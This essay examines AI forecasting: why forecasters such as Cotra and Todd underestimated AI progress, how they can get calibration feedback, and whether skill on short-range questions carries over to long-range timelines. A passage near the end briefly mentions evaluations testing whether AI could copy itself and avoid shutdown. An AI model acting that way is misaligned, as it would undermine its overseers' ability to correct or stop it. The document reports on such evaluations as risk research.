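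Seven weeks later, that forecast looked much too low, because METR, where Cotra now works, had estimated that a new model could handle tasks of about 12 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), she traced the mistake to her choice of trend. The doubling time since 2019 implied about 16 hours by the end of 2026, the faster doubling since 2024 implied 43, and the trend from 2025 alone implied 54. She had started from the long-run trend and adjusted upwards, and concluded that she would have done better to use only the previous year's trend.

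Cotra learned something useful before the question resolved. Other forecasters can learn as quickly by choosing quantities that people measure regularly and writing down which trend each forecast relies on. But the measurement Cotra learned from was uncertain, because METR's 95% confidence interval for the new model ran from 5 to 66 hours and its test suite had only 19 tasks longer than eight hours.

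Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI, describes a very similar correction in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). He had put many of his forecasts halfway between the slower historical trend and the faster recent one. He had also treated a rise in a benchmark score from 2% to 4% as a small step, when on the usual curve it is as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. He fixed both mistakes by the end of 2025 and says his forecasts were more accurate afterwards.

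Todd's experience is some evidence that people can learn from AI questions within a year. But he learned to expect faster progress just before a period when nearly everyone underestimated it, so the correction would have improved his scores even if he had made it for a bad reason. Earlier forecasters had evidence for the opposite correction. *An examination of Metaculus' resolved AI predictions*, from 2021, found weak signs that the site's users had expected more progress than occurred.

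Forecasters who check their record early can also mislead themselves. In August, Cotra scored ten more of her predictions for 2026 in *Hurtling through 2026* (2026). She had given AI about an 80% chance of managing five of the tasks by the end of the year, and about a 20% chance of managing each of the other five. She judged that AI was reaching such milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. Some of the predictions were hard to score. AI systems had clearly solved the hardest problem in the International Mathematical Olympiad, but the two AI models she used for help gave different answers on whether AI could yet organise a child's birthday party.

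Cotra looked at all ten predictions, including those that hadn't come true, which a platform's list of resolved questions may leave out. Suppose someone gives a 30% chance to each of ten events happening by December. By July, two have happened and resolved yes, while the others are still open. The record then contains two 30% forecasts, both for events that happened, so the forecaster looks far too cautious. *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events* (2025) measured this effect using 2,018 events on Metaculus. Only 35 had resolved yes before their scheduled date, but including them raised the share of events that happened, for a given forecast, by 1.47 percentage points. The effect could be much larger for someone with a short record made up mostly of AI milestones. Counting each question only after its original deadline avoids this bias.

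### Ways to get more feedback

In *You should forecast the future of AI*, the computer scientist Carlini (2024) offers a quiz of about 30 questions. Half ask for a probability, and half ask for a range that the person is 90% sure will contain the answer. Carlini wanted to replace vague opinions about AI with claims that could turn out to be wrong, and promised to email people a reminder of their answers every January from 2026 to 2030.

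Yearly emails are slow feedback, and about 15 ranges are too few to tell whether someone's ranges contain the answer 90% or 80% of the time. But if they contain it only half the time, 15 are just enough to show this serious overconfidence at two standard errors, even with a correlation of 0.1. Ranges also show which way a person was wrong and by how much. The quiz is probably most useful as an accurate record of what someone believed, which is hard to reconstruct a few years later.

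A faster method is "pastcasting", or forecasting past events without knowing how they turned out. Forecasters can check their answers immediately, and the questions can come from many years, so they don't all depend on the same surprise. Sempere mentions an app for this but calls such shortcuts imperfect. People who follow AI closely will remember how most of the important questions turned out. They also have to research each question using only what was published before the event, since one careless search can reveal the answer. Pastcasting therefore works better for practicing general calibration than for practicing AI forecasting.

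People who forecast AI can also predict a research paper's results before reading them. For example, they might read the experimental setup, then guess whether removing duplicate documents from a model's training data raised or lowered its benchmark scores. Someone who makes three predictions for each of five papers a week will have more than 700 in a year, and each takes minutes to check. Abstracts often reveal the main result, so forecasters have to be honest about what they had already seen. Researchers also tend to publish methods that worked, so a reader who always predicts that the new method worked will be right most of the time without learning much. Predicting the size of the improvement, or which of two established methods did better, is a harder test.

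## Does skill on short-range AI questions carry over to AI timelines?

Someone who predicts hundreds of research results a year gets plenty of feedback, but only on questions that resolve quickly. A timelines researcher works on questions that may take decades to resolve. Practice on short-range questions helps with these only if the skill carries over. Nobody seems to have tested this directly for AI. The indirect evidence suggests that some good habits carry over, but also that people make different mistakes at long range, which don't show up in short-range scores.

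### The case for transfer

The simplest argument that the skill carries over is that most people start out very overconfident, practice with feedback makes them less so, and few overshoot so far that they end up equally underconfident. A commenter who made this argument online mentioned several studies in which calibration training in one domain improved accuracy in another. The commenter knew of no study showing that training on short-range questions improves long-range forecasts, but saw no reason why long-range questions would be an exception.

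That study still doesn't seem to exist. The closest is an analysis by the research organisation Rethink Priorities of 47,548 forecasts on PredictionBook, a website where hobbyists record predictions. Beginners were overconfident. Among the least active users, events given an 80–90% chance happened only 50–60% of the time. People who made a single forecast had an average Brier score of 0.245, barely better than always saying 50%, while those who made more than 100 averaged 0.153.

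The frequent forecasters may have been better from the start, though. They averaged 0.153 on their first 50 forecasts and 0.156 on their last 50. Other users did worse on the later questions, so those may have been harder, but any benefit from practice was small.

Both beginners and frequent users also overestimated how often events would happen when the outcome was more than a year away, and this error grew with the time range. Rethink Priorities fitted a straight-line correction for each time range to forecasts from people who had made at least 25. The table applies those corrections to three example forecasts.

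| Time until the question resolved | 90% becomes | 70% becomes | 30% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 year | 83% | 64% | 27% |
| 1–3 years | 71% | 53% | 17% |
| 3–5 years | 72% | 54% | 18% |
| Over 5 years | 66% | 49% | 15% |

A forecaster who learned only from questions that resolve within a year would lower a 70% forecast to 64%, but 70% forecasts made more than five years ahead needed to fall to about 49%. These corrections are rough and partly reflect which questions people chose to ask. They would also have made forecasts worse on many recent AI questions, where events came sooner than people expected. The analysis didn't compare each person's short-range accuracy with their own long-range accuracy, which would show whether short-range skill carries over.

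Economic forecasts also suggest that short-range results can teach the wrong lessons for long-range forecasting. Halperin and Mazlish (2025) studied surveys of economic expectations from 89 countries, looking up to ten years ahead. Respondents underreacted to news when forecasting the next year and overreacted when forecasting two or more years ahead. *Forecasters get more overconfident the further into the future they look* (Axios, 2024) reports that economic forecasters gave ranges that were too wide for periods under a year and too narrow for one to two years. Forecasters who learned only from their short-range results would have reacted more strongly and narrowed their ranges, making their longer forecasts worse.

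### Does practice teach people to expect too little change?

Sempere worries that short-range forecasters pick up habits that work when forecasting months ahead but fail when forecasting decades ahead, such as assuming that things will change more slowly than people think. They may not know where the intuition came from, which would make it hard to drop.

His example is a catastrophe with a 2% chance of happening each year. The chance of none in ten years is 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%. If none happens, a forecaster who said 0% every year has a perfect Brier score of 0, and one who correctly said 2% has 0.0004. If the catastrophe happens once, their average scores are 0.1 and 0.096, so even then the mistake barely worsens the Brier score.

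Metaculus's logarithmic score penalizes understating a small risk much more than Good Judgment Open's Brier score does. If a catastrophe has a 2% chance of happening each year, a forecaster who enters 0.1%, Metaculus's minimum, instead of 2% gains about 3 points in each year without it and loses about 430 when it happens. But the forecaster still comes out ahead in 82% of ten-year records, because the catastrophe doesn't happen in those years. The error would show much sooner across a hundred unrelated questions with the same yearly odds, since there is an 87% chance that at least one of the events would happen in the first year.

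Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament suggest that expecting little change can be right on one subject and wrong on another. In 2022, 169 superforecasters and specialists forecast 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and 38 of the questions had resolved by mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports the results. The table shows the average probabilities each group gave to what AI went on to achieve.

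| AI result | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading comprehension) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Superforecasters and specialists both underestimated AI progress, superforecasters especially. Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, though superforecasters were closer. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, against median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from specialists. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters were no more accurate than a simple rule of predicting no change. That rule tends to do well on unlikely events and slow-moving quantities, which many of the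 questions were about.

Sempere's worry therefore applies most to people who practise on general questions. Anyone who practised on AI benchmarks in these years would have repeatedly scored badly for expecting little change. They might have learned to expect fast progress instead, which could also prove wrong over twenty years if progress slows.

### Do better short-range forecasters have different timelines?

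If short-range skill carried over, the best short-range forecasters' long-range views might deserve more weight. Sempere calls weighting long-range forecasts by short-range accuracy a "Faustian bargain" because people who are good at one kind of forecasting aren't guaranteed to be good at the other.

The tournament's organisers checked whether accuracy on the 38 resolved questions correlated with higher or lower estimates of the risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Short-range skill could still help at long range, because this test would miss skill that makes estimates more accurate without raising or lowering their average. Suppose the best possible estimate of some risk is 5%. Skilled forecasters all say something near 5%, while half of the unskilled ones say almost 0% and the other half say 10%. Both groups average about 5%, so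 the correlation is zero even though skill has carried over perfectly.

The correlation would appear only if the less accurate forecasters mostly erred in one direction. Even then, scores based on 38 questions are noisy, which would make a real relationship look weaker. The result does mean that neither optimists nor pessimists can cite the tournament's best forecasters as support. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that specialists were more pessimistic than the other forecasters, especially about AI, and that four months of discussion barely changed either group's views.

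The AI Digest survey on 2025 bears more directly on timelines, because participants also said when they expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Those who expected this by 2030 tended to predict higher benchmark scores, but Epoch AI found that they did about as well on the benchmark questions as everyone else. They averaged −0.014, compared with +0.059 for the others, a difference that wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.39). Higher scores are better, and individual scores ran from about −6 to 2.

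By October 2026, Todd had scored 18 months of AI forecasts and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had underestimated it less, and AI company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion by July. Todd himself had expected AI to take until about 2030 to do as well on FrontierMath as it did in September 2026. Events have moved 70–90% as fast as in the *AI 2027* scenario, making it one of the most accurate forecasts he reviewed.

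This is better evidence about whether skill carries over between subjects than between time ranges. Superforecasters earned their title mostly on geopolitics, and their skill didn't carry over fully to AI, even at short range. Similarly, Lifland was ninth on Metaculus's overall leaderboard in 2022 but finished 70th of 146 in an AI forecasting contest that year. Todd's comparison also covers a single period of fast progress, when anyone inclined to expect it would have looked skilled.

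### What is known about accuracy over decades

In Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), Luke Muehlhauser concluded that we can learn very little from old long-range forecasts, so they are little help in identifying who is good at making them. Many were too vague to check. In 1964, for example, forecasters predicted "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000 without defining them. Forecasters rarely gave probabilities, so nobody can measure their calibration, and there was usually no simple forecasting method to compare their predictions with. The Good Judgment Project avoided most of these problems, but its questions mostly ran for one to six months.

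Tetlock wrote in 2015 that there was no evidence anyone could forecast geopolitics or economics ten years ahead, beyond the obvious, but he later found a little evidence in his own files. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2024), Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored forecasts from 1988 and 1997 about which countries would become declared nuclear powers and which borders would change within 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists in nuclear proliferation were more accurate than other forecasters on the nuclear questions, with an average Brier score of 0.034 against 0.057 (lower is better). Specialists in border disputes did no better than others on the border questions, at 0.097 against 0.092. As forecasts reached further ahead, accuracy fell about 2.5 times faster on borders than on nuclear weapons.

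So an advantage on five-year forecasts could persist on 25-year forecasts, at least on one subject. But this advantage came from knowing the field, and the study didn't test forecasting practice. It was also very small, with 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Tetlock and colleagues say they chose easy questions and that the period was calm.

They also found a real case of the problem Sempere describes. In 1997 the proliferation specialists gave nuclear war a 5% chance within ten years, and the others gave it 13%. No nuclear war occurred, so the specialists scored better. A single war by 2007 would have reversed the ranking, giving the specialists a Brier score of 0.85 and the others 0.73.

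Long-range questions also require arithmetic that short-range ones rarely test. If an event has a constant chance *f* of happening in each period, its chance of happening within *T* periods is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*T*. A 20% chance in five years implies 36% in ten years and 67% in 25. Forecasters who gave an event at least a 10% chance of happening within five years mostly raised their estimates too little for longer periods. The chance of advanced AI probably isn't constant, because money and computing power keep growing, but the formula still helps check whether someone's answers for 2030 and 2050 are consistent.

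### What timelines need besides calibration

Tournament questions come with their rules already written, but a timelines researcher has to decide what "human-level AI" means, and Yagudin knew of at least five definitions. The researcher then needs data on trends such as computing power and the efficiency of algorithms, and a model of how those inputs lead to new abilities. Sempere points out that forecasting sites reward people for answering many questions quickly, which discourages this slower work. He also cites a review of past futurists by the writer Dan Luu, who found that the more accurate ones understood their subjects deeply and tended to learn from their mistakes. Of these two strengths, tournament practice mainly helps with learning from mistakes.

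The researcher also needs a view on what benchmark scores imply. Epoch AI illustrates this with Lifland and Ege Erdil, a cofounder of the AI company Mechanize. Lifland's median date for human-level AI was around 2031, while Erdil had argued publicly that it was decades away. They could agree on how fast benchmark scores would rise and still disagree about timelines, because Erdil thinks the scores are weaker evidence of progress towards AI that can do everything people do. If they forecast the same scores, a benchmark tournament would rank them equally, however long it ran. Questions about revenue or the share of work done with AI are a better test of this disagreement, since the answers depend on whether AI is useful outside the benchmarks.

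### Using short-range results as evidence

Short-range questions can also inform timelines directly, even if forecasting them doesn't build much skill. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 30% chance that AI is on a fast path and a 70% chance that it is on a slow one. AI has a 60% chance of reaching a certain benchmark score by December if it is on the fast path, and a 20% chance if it is on the slow path. If AI reaches the score, the chance of the fast path rises to 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.14), or about 56%. If the score were equally likely on both paths, the chance of the fast path would stay at 30% even if the result was surprising.

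Lifland made an update of this kind in 2022, after he and most other forecasters had badly underestimated progress on MATH. He raised his probability of transformative AI (AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did) by 2036 from slightly more than 10% to about 20%, and moved his median from about 2060 to around 2050. His median for AI winning gold at the mathematics olympiad moved further, from 2047 to 2033, which was still eight years too late.

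Lifland had no clear model of which abilities AI still lacked, so he was adjusting his timelines by how surprised he felt, an approach he called very brittle. When a reader suggested that a run of underestimates meant human-level AI would also come sooner than expected, he warned against reading too much into a few benchmarks. Forecasters had slightly overestimated progress on earlier AI questions.

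In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI risk and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters, for eight weeks. Participants looked for short-range questions, resolving by 2030, whose answers would do the most to bring the two groups' views closer together. By the end, the worried group's median estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%.

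One of the best questions was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The institute expected the answer to shrink the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, or by roughly 5%. Questions about near-term economic effects and progress on many AI capabilities, which are common tournament topics, seemed even less useful for narrowing the gap.

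That study was about risk, though. The groups disagreed much less about whether powerful AI was coming, and both gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in nearly all economically important kinds of thinking by 2100. Benchmark questions may therefore be more informative about timelines than about catastrophe.

### Tests still to come

More of the persuasion tournament's questions resolve in 2030, eight years after people answered them. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and specialists 9%. The Forecasting Research Institute plans to check whether the people who did well on the first 38 questions also do well on these. That will be the most direct test so far of whether short-range skill carries over to longer forecasts, though many AI timelines are longer than eight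 years.

The institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which began in June 2025, should provide more data on AI specifically. It surveys more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public every month until 2028, on questions that run from the near future to 2040. Researchers will be able to compare the same people's accuracy over several time ranges, and the participants' written explanations will help them see why someone was right.

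One of the panel's long-range questions may already have an answer. The median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a set of famous open problems in mathematics. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. If the solution holds up, researchers could check whether the panel's better short-range forecasters had given a higher probability. But long-range questions that resolve early are mostly ones where AI moved fast, so for many years such checks will favour people who expected fast progress, whether or not they are right about the remaining questions.
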